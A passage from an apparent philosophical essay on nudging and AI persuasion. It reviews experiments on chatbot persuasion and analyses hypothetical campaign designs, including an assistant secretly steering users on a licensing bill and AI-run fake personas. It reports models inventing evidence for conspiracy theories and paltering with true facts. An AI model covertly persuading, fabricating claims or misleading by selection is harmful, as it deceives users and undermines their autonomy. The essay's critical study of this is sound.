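Teng and colleagues' experiment was small. Participants changed their moral ratings, but nobody asked whether they approved of what the chatbot had done, or whether they would use their new standards to judge it. A much larger study by Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, found that a model prompted to manipulate could change beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health. But a belief about a policy is different from a moral standard, so Teng and colleagues' finding still needs a larger replication.

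Even so, persuasion in the licensing campaign could shape the judgment voters later use to evaluate it. A voter might at first think it only mildly wrong for a company to secretly train a risky model, then come to think it outrageous after talking to Version 3's hidden persuader for a few weeks. If she then learns about the persuader, she may feel that such companies deserved to have it used against them.

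Sugden's story about the medical website suggests a partial remedy. We could tell the voter how the campaign persuaded her, let her hear the best case on the other side, and then ask whether she still approves. If she does, her approval counts for more, although she is still someone the campaign has changed. Another approach is to use a standard that doesn't depend on the persuaded person's judgment. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes one such test, DeliberationBench, which compares how AI systems shift opinions with how organised public deliberation shifts them.

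The legal theorist Sylvie Delacroix thinks a person can be harmed even when her approval is sincere and none of her beliefs have changed. The abstract of her paper *Below Belief* appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026). Her concern is "receptivity to emergent salience", the ability to notice that something matters when nothing in one's habits marks it as significant. A chatbot with a memory tailors its answers to each user's profile. Over time this may narrow what the user can perceive as important, even as she remains content with who she has become, or proud of it. Delacroix counts this as harm to a capacity, which experiments on persuasion would not detect.

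Suppose an assistant remembers that a user runs a small business. Whenever she asks about the licensing bill, it explains what the bill would cost small firms. It has no hidden agenda, and it serves the ends she has shown so far, but it never prompts her to think about accidents or her grandchildren. If Delacroix is right, an assistant could harm its user by faithfully following "as judged by themselves". Delacroix's claim is hard to test, because a person with a narrowed capacity and a person with settled interests would both say they are happy. Newspapers and friends also tell people what they expect to hear. The claim is still a reason to want an assistant that sometimes raises considerations its user has never asked about, on both sides of the bill.

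### Doesn't everyone want to survive?

Supporters of the bill have a good reply to much of this. Almost nobody wants to die in a catastrophe. If unlicensed AI could kill a great many people, an opponent of the bill is like a driver heading for a collapsed bridge, and warning her serves a goal she already has. The reply also avoids the circularity, since she wanted to survive before the campaign started.

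The "as judged by themselves" standard works well for a voter who has never heard of the risk. Like Meredith, she lacks information about something she cares about, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that people had kept it from her. This is a reason to tell the public about the risk.

To justify winning her support for the bill, however, the reply needs two more premises. One is that unlicensed AI seriously threatens her survival, and the other is that the bill would reduce the threat at a price she would accept. Consider three opponents who want to live as much as anybody does:

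- Anna has read about the danger and thinks it remote.
- Ben takes the danger seriously. He believes that licences would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies that nobody could check, and that this would make a catastrophe more likely.
- Carla agrees that the bill would make the world slightly safer. Her son has an illness that she hopes AI will help to cure, and she doesn't want to slow it down.

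A campaign that says Anna would change her mind if she were better informed assumes what it has to prove, because AI researchers themselves disagree about the risk of catastrophe. A doctor can say this about a smoker who doubts that cigarettes cause cancer, because the evidence is overwhelming. The campaign may also be wrong about Ben. If he is right, persuading him works against the goal that was supposed to justify it. The trade association could also appeal to survival, by arguing that licences would delay cures or weaken the country's defences.

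Carla's case is different because more facts might not change her mind. The campaign would have to change how she weighs her son's chances against a small gain in safety for everyone. Someone may fairly tell her that other people's children count too. That is a decent moral argument, but accepting it would mean giving something up.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that people, Carla included, can be wrong about their own values. Nissan-Rozen explains in *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy* that, for Hurley, a person exercises autonomy by looking for the most coherent account of herself as someone who acts for reasons, and can do this only with the help of others. On this view, a nudge that encourages such reflection need not threaten autonomy. A chatbot might therefore help Carla by pointing out a tension between her hopes for her son and her fears for his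 future. It would stop helping if it had already decided how she must resolve that tension, as a campaign for the bill has.

Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) argues that democracy is far better than even the best-intentioned technocracy at discovering people's real interests. It does this partly through objections such as Ben's and Carla's, which could lead the legislature to add outside inspections or an exemption for medical research to the bill. If a campaign talks people out of such objections without answering them, the legislature may pass a worse bill and never learn why people had opposed it.

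## Easy resistance and the strength of nudges and AI persuasion

Thaler and Sunstein required that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai tried to supply one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), in response to a worry like Rebonato's that people may be unable to turn nudges down in practice.

### What makes an influence easy to resist

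On Saghai's account, an influence preserves a person's freedom of choice only if it leaves her options open and she could easily decline to go along with it if she didn't want to. She can resist it easily when three conditions hold:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that the pressure triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances make it much harder for her to use these capacities.

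The definition requires the capacity to notice, so a nudge can meet the definition even if most people never notice it. Saghai cites psychological evidence that people unconsciously monitor their own behaviour and become alert when it clashes with their aims. For example, a customer who came for cake and finds herself holding a salad will probably stop and think. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, likewise distinguish whether a nudge is easy to resist from whether it is transparent.

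Factors such as time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction, deference to authority and cognitive load (how much a person has to keep in mind at once) can weaken these capacities. Saghai describes a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can attend to the side effects only with effort, so they can resist the advertisement, but not easily. Saghai calls such influences "behavioural prods" and reserves "nudge" for those that an average member of the target group can easily resist. His definition is narrower than Thaler and Sunstein's from 2008, under which a default that hardly anyone can resist is still a nudge.

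Deception can also turn a nudge into a prod. Universities in Montana ran a campaign telling students, accurately, that 81 percent of the state's college students had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai argues that if the universities had inflated the figure, students would have found the message harder to resist, because they expect a university to be truthful and so scrutinize its claims less.

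This condition supports the claim that nudges respect autonomy better than the formal right to opt out supports it, since even the targets of Hausman and Welch's subliminal message keep that right. If a person could easily have refused and went along anyway, her choice is some evidence of what she wants. But Saghai doesn't think every easily resistible influence is permissible. He thinks some choices, such as certain end-of-life and reproductive choices, matter so much to a self-determining life that they should be as free as possible from other people's control. Voting on a law is plausibly another such choice, since it is one of the few ways people can control the institutions that govern them. If so, a campaign should use what Saghai calls rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons they are in a position to evaluate.

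Saghai's definition depends on whether a person could refuse if she didn't want to go along, but someone with no view has no contrary wish to act on. He accepts that his criterion doesn't apply to influences that create a preference from nothing. This limit matters for politics because a campaign about AI licences would often create preferences that way. We can partly fix the problem by relying on a more general wish, which almost everyone has, not to be talked into something on bad grounds. We can then ask whether a voter could easily have withheld her agreement if the grounds were bad.

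### How strong nudges are

Critics and defenders of nudging long assumed that nudges have large effects. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) seemed to confirm this. It combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which on an IQ test would be about six and a half points. The first published version gave 0.45, the figure quoted in erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #2*.

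Journals tend to publish experiments that work, so the published average is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues judged this publication bias to be moderate, and correcting for moderate bias lowered their estimate to 0.31. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it to be severe. They re-analysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias, weighting each by how well it predicts the data. Because some studies reported several results, they also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

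| Type of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than these results justify. For structural nudges, the plausible range in the main corrected analysis ran from 0.00 to 0.43, so such nudges may do nothing or quite a lot. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within every type of nudge, so some nudges may work well even if the average is near zero. The research blog Data Colada doubts that an average over such different interventions means anything.

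DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided leaving out failed trials by obtaining every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run. The 126 trials in their data covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, an 8.0 percent increase over the share without the nudge. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4 percent. They attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, which inflates the average effect more when trials are small. The academic trials had 484 participants on average, and the nudge units' trials had about 10,000.

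The nudge units' figure is the best estimate of what a typical government nudge achieves, which is that one or two more people in a hundred take up the offer. But automatic pension enrolment raised participation by 37 percentage points at the company Madrian and Shea studied, so the effect of a typical nudge is a poor guide to the effect of a strong default.

According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of work on self-regulation, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. This is what we would expect if people can decline nudges that go against their wishes. It is better evidence that nudges are easy to resist than the fact that most people do not follow most of them, because someone who throws away a letter unopened hasn't followed the nudge but hasn't resisted it either.

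Nudges can also be wrong even when their effects are weak. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, argues that a nudge's benefits shrink in proportion to its effect, but many of its moral harms do not. He is replying to the argument that a less effective nudge does less moral harm because it interferes less with people's choices. A hidden nudge that moves one person in a hundred is just as hidden as one that moves fifty. An official who tries to get around people's reasoning also shows them some disrespect even if the attempt fails. By the same reasoning, the sponsors of the network of fake people in Version 4 couldn't excuse it on the grounds that it had changed hardly any votes.

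### How strong AI persuasion is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

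The expert debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second round, 43 of them returned and trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude compared with control | AI's lead |
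|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's two leads over debaters come from slightly different calculations. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI systems in its own experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been due to chance. No individual human in any group had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

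The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed attitudes more.

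In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donors were deciding about fractions of a pound, and that the result may not carry over to real fundraising.

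Most of the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation in the spring might therefore have little effect on an autumn vote on the licensing bill, although a general-purpose assistant could raise the subject again every week.

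### Why the numbers can't be lined up

The AI's 13 points and the nudge units' 1.4 measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that AI persuasion is about nine times stronger. The 1.4 points are the share of people in the trial who did something they otherwise wouldn't have done. The 13 points are an average movement along a scale, which doesn't measure how many people changed sides.

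Suppose ten voters each rate the licensing bill at 35 out of 100, and a chatbot moves each of them to 45. The average shift is ten points, yet all ten still lean against the bill. If they had started at 45, the same shift would have turned all ten into supporters. (The donation figures are different again, since each point is a penny out of a pound.)

People may also act differently without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, the conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points but moved support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, while attitudes changed mainly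 among those who didn't.

The correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, there could still be a moderate link. But supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, which suggests that persuading and mobilising people are different tasks.

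The petition and nudge unit results at least both count people who acted, but the comparison is still unfair. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to take part in a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average, while the nudge units dealt with members of the public who had other things to do.

### People have to listen first

A campaign has to get a voter's attention before it can persuade her. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that laboratory studies measure only acceptance. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but would be much harder to use on a large scale. Their chatbots, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, were only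 about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The newer models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments might lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they would not get people to open the chat.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part for the same reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, saying that laboratory persuasion does not translate into the real world. His most useful evidence comes from a campaign that sent chatbot text messages to voters before the November 2026 American midterm elections. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

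Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and that Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. But polls miss for many reasons, and AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with an AI. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of five operations gained a real audience, though a successful operation might have escaped detection. Some evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum for debating opinions, and the accounts changed more minds than almost all human users did. However, people visit that forum to argue, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention.

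The difficulty of getting attention protects voters from some versions more than others. It is a serious obstacle for Version 1, the open campaign chatbot, because a voter has to choose to hear a sponsor's case. Version 2, which hides its aim, also has to get people to open it, though some will because they expect a neutral explanation. The fake people in Version 4 must compete with everything else on social media. Version 3, the hidden persuader inside a trusted assistant, has no such problem, because its users already rely on the assistant and ask it about AI regulation themselves. Tadepalli limits his argument to direct messages and sets aside what an AI could do if it controlled a platform. His evidence is therefore least reassuring about Version 3.

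A campaign chatbot is in one respect easier to resist than a default, the most famous nudge, because people can resist the chatbot by ignoring it. An employee who never reads the letter about her pension still ends up in the plan, while a voter who never answers the chatbot's text message keeps her opinion.

### Good arguments move people too

As with the free school lunches, a large average effect does not prove that an influence is hard to resist. If a railway announces that the 8.15 train is cancelled, nearly everyone leaves the platform because they have been given a good reason, and nobody has lost control of their choice. Saghai classes rational persuasion as "fully noncontrolling", however many people it convinces, as long as they can evaluate the reasons they are given.

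So we need to know whether participants in these experiments could evaluate what the AI told them. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that many could not. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that the AI had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false. People who can't tell true claims from false ones would be easy to influence with either.

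Few people could check 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation. Long replies impose the cognitive load on Saghai's list, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this load may have left participants less opportunity to argue back. Participants could also have been using the number of facts as a reasonable shortcut for judging expertise, since someone who can produce many facts often knows the subject. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

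People who already held an opinion could also be persuaded. Of those who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans. Some may have been lukewarm opponents who heard a good argument for the first time. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

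People may also fail to resist because they see no point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they assumed that the AI's opinion was fixed. Chen and colleagues found no such difference when they varied whether a chatbot presented itself as human or AI in a conversation about immigration. The results may differ because people defend their political views more readily than their exercise routines. But if Tomaino's finding holds for politics, even the openly labelled chatbot in Version 1 would meet less resistance than a human canvasser using the same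 words.

Comparing how well the same AI persuades people with good evidence and with bad evidence would test resistibility better than measuring the size of the effect. People who accept the good case and reject the bad one have kept control, even if the good case convinces nearly everyone. They haven't kept control if both cases convince them equally, even when the average effect is small. The same test applies to both the advocacy group and the trade association.

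### Could a limit on speed and length keep AI persuasion mild?

People tolerate nudges partly because most of them are mild. The experiment that slowed the AI down suggests that a rule might make AI persuasion milder too, for example by limiting campaign chatbots to about 50 words per message and making them wait a minute and a half between messages. This would give voters more time to think and fewer claims to check. It would also pass the mirror test, since a regulator could enforce it without deciding who is right about the bill.

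The evidence for this rule is limited, however. At human speed and length, the AI still matched coached debaters, who moved opinion by almost ten points. If every campaign chatbot were held to human speed and length, each voter would still have a conversation partner as persuasive as an elite debater, and a campaign could run many of these conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also limited speed and length together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two mattered. And the effect may have been smaller because people heard fewer claims, including fewer true ones, rather than because they judged the claims better. Participants felt that they had learned less from the slower AI.

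A word limit might do even less to stop a campaign from mobilising people. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that all eight strategies increased signing. Prompting people to plan how they would act, or to commit themselves step by step, worked somewhat better than giving them information about the issue. A chatbot can use fewer than 300 words to ask a sympathetic voter which evening she will write to her representative, so the licensing campaign could keep to the limit and still get many people to write to the legislature.

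A general word limit would also not suit an ordinary assistant, because a user who asks for a full explanation of the bill should be able to get one. A more sensible limit would apply only to chatbots that campaign for a side, and would let the voter ask for more detail whenever she wanted it. Letting her set the pace is closer to what Saghai means by easy resistance than fixing the number of words.

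For the hidden versions, a speed limit could make the problem worse, because participants rated the slower AI as more human than the fast one, by 7.5 points out of 100. The operator of Version 4 already has a reason to make its fake people type slowly, and could get around a word limit by splitting one long argument among twenty of them.

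## Exploiting biases, giving reasons and manipulating

Even a nudge that people can easily resist may be objectionable if it works by exploiting a bias, which is a systematic error of judgment. Many famous nudges seem to depend on one. The practical ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre compares two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. You could engage her reasoning by working out with her what compound interest would do for her savings. Or you could bypass it by changing the default on her form, knowing that most people accept defaults.

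The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many nudges work through biases.
2. An influence that works through a bias bypasses the person's reasoning.
3. Bypassing a person's reasoning disrespects her autonomy.
4. So many nudges disrespect autonomy, even if they leave every option open and do people good.

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that under such influences "we are not fully in control of our actions". Hausman and Welch have a similar worry about people's control over their own deliberation.

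The inevitability argument is no defence here either. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) compares it to the excuse of a man on a crowded subway car who can't help bumping into people, and so bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

The premise that nudges exploit biases is true of defaults but false of many other nudges. A calorie label gives people information, and a cooling-off period counteracts haste. Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. It is odd to complain that a nudge exploits a bias when it corrects one. Still, someone chooses what goes on a label, and nutrition facts draw attention to health and away from taste.

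The third premise needs a small correction, because bypassing someone's reasoning is a reason against an influence that other reasons can outweigh. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems to support her autonomy overall, though it would have been better if the friend had found another way. Most of the debate concerns the second premise.

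### Can people reason well while someone nudges them?

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink: Nudging Is Giving Reasons* (2019), Neil Levy rejects the second premise. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. A default can do this. For example, an employee who has no time to study pensions, but sees that her employer has picked a plan, has some reason to think the plan is suitable. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from people.

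The same mechanisms also respond to bad reasons. A tobacco advertisement may draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy answers that the mechanism misfires in such cases. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic but points out that Levy needs an independent way to tell when a mechanism is misfiring. Levy describes the mechanisms as fast, effortless and mostly unconscious, but we can't tell from that description which of their results to trust.

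Parmer's own reply looks at the rules people follow. A heuristic is a rule for deciding on the basis of a few considerations instead of all of them. One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough, and another is to do nothing if you don't know enough to choose. On Parmer's account, a nudge is a feature of the setting that makes it possible to use a rule like this. A person who follows the rule can still be reasoning well if she meets two conditions:

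- The rule is a good one for her situation.
- She can drop the rule when she sees a reason to.

Heuristics often meet the first condition. Counting an option's good and bad features, with equal weight for each, can predict its quality better than a standard statistical method if there are many features and they tend to occur together. Accepting a default is sensible if an expert chose it. The second condition is harder to check. A diner who suspects that the cafeteria's "wellness guru" cares mainly about profits has a reason to ignore the order of the food, but Parmer knows of no study that directly tests whether such a suspicion interrupts the habit of following it.

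Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a few extra votes, perhaps because some voters pick the first name. Parmer says that this would be a bad heuristic even if the best candidates came first, because the voters would deny that a candidate's position on the list is a reason to choose her. An AI assistant that always gave the supporters' case for the licensing bill first could sway users through a similar habit, which they would disown if they noticed it.

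So the second premise is false as a general claim. But Parmer doesn't think this clears nudging of the charge of manipulation, because someone can take advantage of people even when they reason well. In Parmer's example, a grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks at the same price by the tills. Shoppers take the first snack that is good enough, which is a reasonable way to buy a snack, and go home with the worse one. Parmer calls this manipulation even though the grocer relied on the shoppers' reasoning without interfering with it.

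The bias objection therefore doesn't cover everything people dislike about being steered. An AI system that argues for a bill can likewise keep giving reasons and rely on voters to weigh them sensibly.

### Three definitions of manipulation

Philosophers' competing definitions of manipulation give different verdicts on the same cases.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He offers this as a description of many cases because he thinks no single definition covers them all. His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, required that the influence not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. The word "sufficiently" allowed for mild emotional appeals.

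Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025) holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to something that hardly matters. It may also be acting against one's better judgment, as people do when they give in to pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it. Other philosophers have proposed a variant in which the manipulator hides only the intention behind the influence. For example, a customer may know that a salesman is influencing him but believe that the salesman wants to help.

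The table applies the three accounts to the same four cases.

| Case | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer sets a pension default and explains it in a clear letter | No, since the employee can reflect and leave | No, unless she stays by mistake | No |
| A surgeon who wants consent mentions the 90 percent who survive and not the 10 percent who die | Probably | Yes, if the patient ends up underrating the risk | Yes, since few patients would notice |
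| A teenager nags a parent for a new phone | Probably | Yes, if the parent gives in against her better judgment | No |
| Facebook shows some users fewer cheerful posts for a week | Yes | Only if their moods no longer suit their situation | Yes |

The last case is real, and Sunstein opens the first chapter of *Manipulation* with it. In 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the feeds of 689,003 users, removing some posts with positive words for one group and some posts with negative words for another.

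Each definition has a weakness. The hidden-influence account misses nagging, which is manipulative but obvious. Noggle's account depends on knowing what counts as a mistake, and some philosophers doubt that people who yield to pressure always act against their better judgment. Sunstein's definition covers the most cases but doesn't specify how much respect for reflection is enough. He accepts this because he wants a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition will do for that.

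### AI systems persuade mainly with facts

The best experiments provide little support for the view that AI will persuade people by exploiting biases. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They told the models to use one of eight strategies. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling or reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Others were simpler, such as concentrating on facts and evidence.

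The facts strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

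Claims became less accurate as the AI made more of them. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining every feature that made the AI more persuasive would raise the effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. Conversations that combined these features contained about 22 claims, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained fewer than six, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

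These figures don't show that the falsehoods caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. If so, an honest AI persuader needn't be weak, but a developer who trains a model only to persuade may unintentionally end up with one that makes false claims.

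A different kind of experiment removes the facts from an argument and measures how well it still persuades. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with an AI that argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

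| What the AI did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argued against the theory with evidence (standard version) | 10.9 points |
| Gave information without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Argued in what participants knew was a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued after participants had learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

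Only the last change made a clear difference, and it removed about two thirds of the effect. A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, suggests that the effect doesn't depend much on conversation either. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, and a full conversation lowered it by 14.6. Belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

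The first experiment could detect only large differences, of six or seven points, so several of the other features may matter a little. The "no facts" version lacked reasoning and counterargument as well as facts, and used stories and appeals to feeling instead. The result supports the view that evidence and argument together account for most of the persuasive effect, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

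*Just the Facts* also found that a short version of the AI, which made about a third fewer claims than the standard one, was at least as effective. This suggests that more claims don't always persuade better. A believer in a conspiracy theory usually has particular reasons for it, and one fact that answers such a reason may persuade them more than a dozen that don't. Someone with a vague opinion about a policy has fewer reasons to answer, so the number of claims may matter more.

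Both studies give some support to defenders of AI persuasion. If evidence is what persuades people, AI persuasion seems closer to the friend who does the sums than to the one who changes the default. Version 1 of the licensing campaign, the open chatbot, would then pass the bias test easily, and Version 3, the assistant that secretly argues for the bill, would pass it too.

### The same method works for false conclusions

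In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept a good case more readily than a bad one. Over four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o:

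| Version of the AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Participants didn't seem to notice that one case was worse. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that argued for the theory higher than the AI that argued against it, both for its arguments and for telling them something new, and they thought the two were about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues explain this by saying that people can't check claims during a conversation.

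Arguing for the truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved 7 percent that far. Participants were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The arguments against reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while the arguments in favour raised it by less than 9 points with each of the four models. This caution may not extend to voting, which is done in private.

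The effect of false arguments was also reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. It is reassuring that people revised their beliefs when they learned the truth, but nobody would arrange such a conversation for the users of Version 3.

Telling the AI to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting the theories. This was partly because in about 15 percent of the conversations it failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against the theory after setting out the real evidence. In the rest, it argued as instructed but had 64 percent of the effect of the ordinary version. The instruction did not detectably weaken its arguments against the theories.

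An honest design is therefore possible, but not all developers provide one. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to support them, and belief fell by 14 points.

Belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points under the accuracy instruction, which is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to judge persuasion by whether its claims are true. Only 6 percent of the AI's claims in those conversations were clearly false, and belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An AI system can palter by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the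 context that would explain them.

### What the bias test misses

AI persuasion can thus give people reasons and still mislead them. Suppose a chatbot wants to persuade a voter that the licensing bill is necessary. It could go wrong in three ways that have little to do with biases:

- **Falsehood:** It describes an accident with an AI system that never happened.
- **Selection:** It describes ten real accidents and leaves out that the bill wouldn't have applied to any of the systems involved.
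- **Volume:** It makes forty claims in a quarter of an hour, so that she can't check more than a few of them.

Noggle's account works best for falsehood and selection. The invented accident gives the voter a false belief. So do the ten real accidents, because she now thinks the bill would have prevented them, although every sentence she read was true. The account is harder to apply to volume. If the forty claims are true and representative, she may have made no mistake. But if she comes away far more confident than she should be, given how little she could check, her confidence is itself a faulty state of mind.

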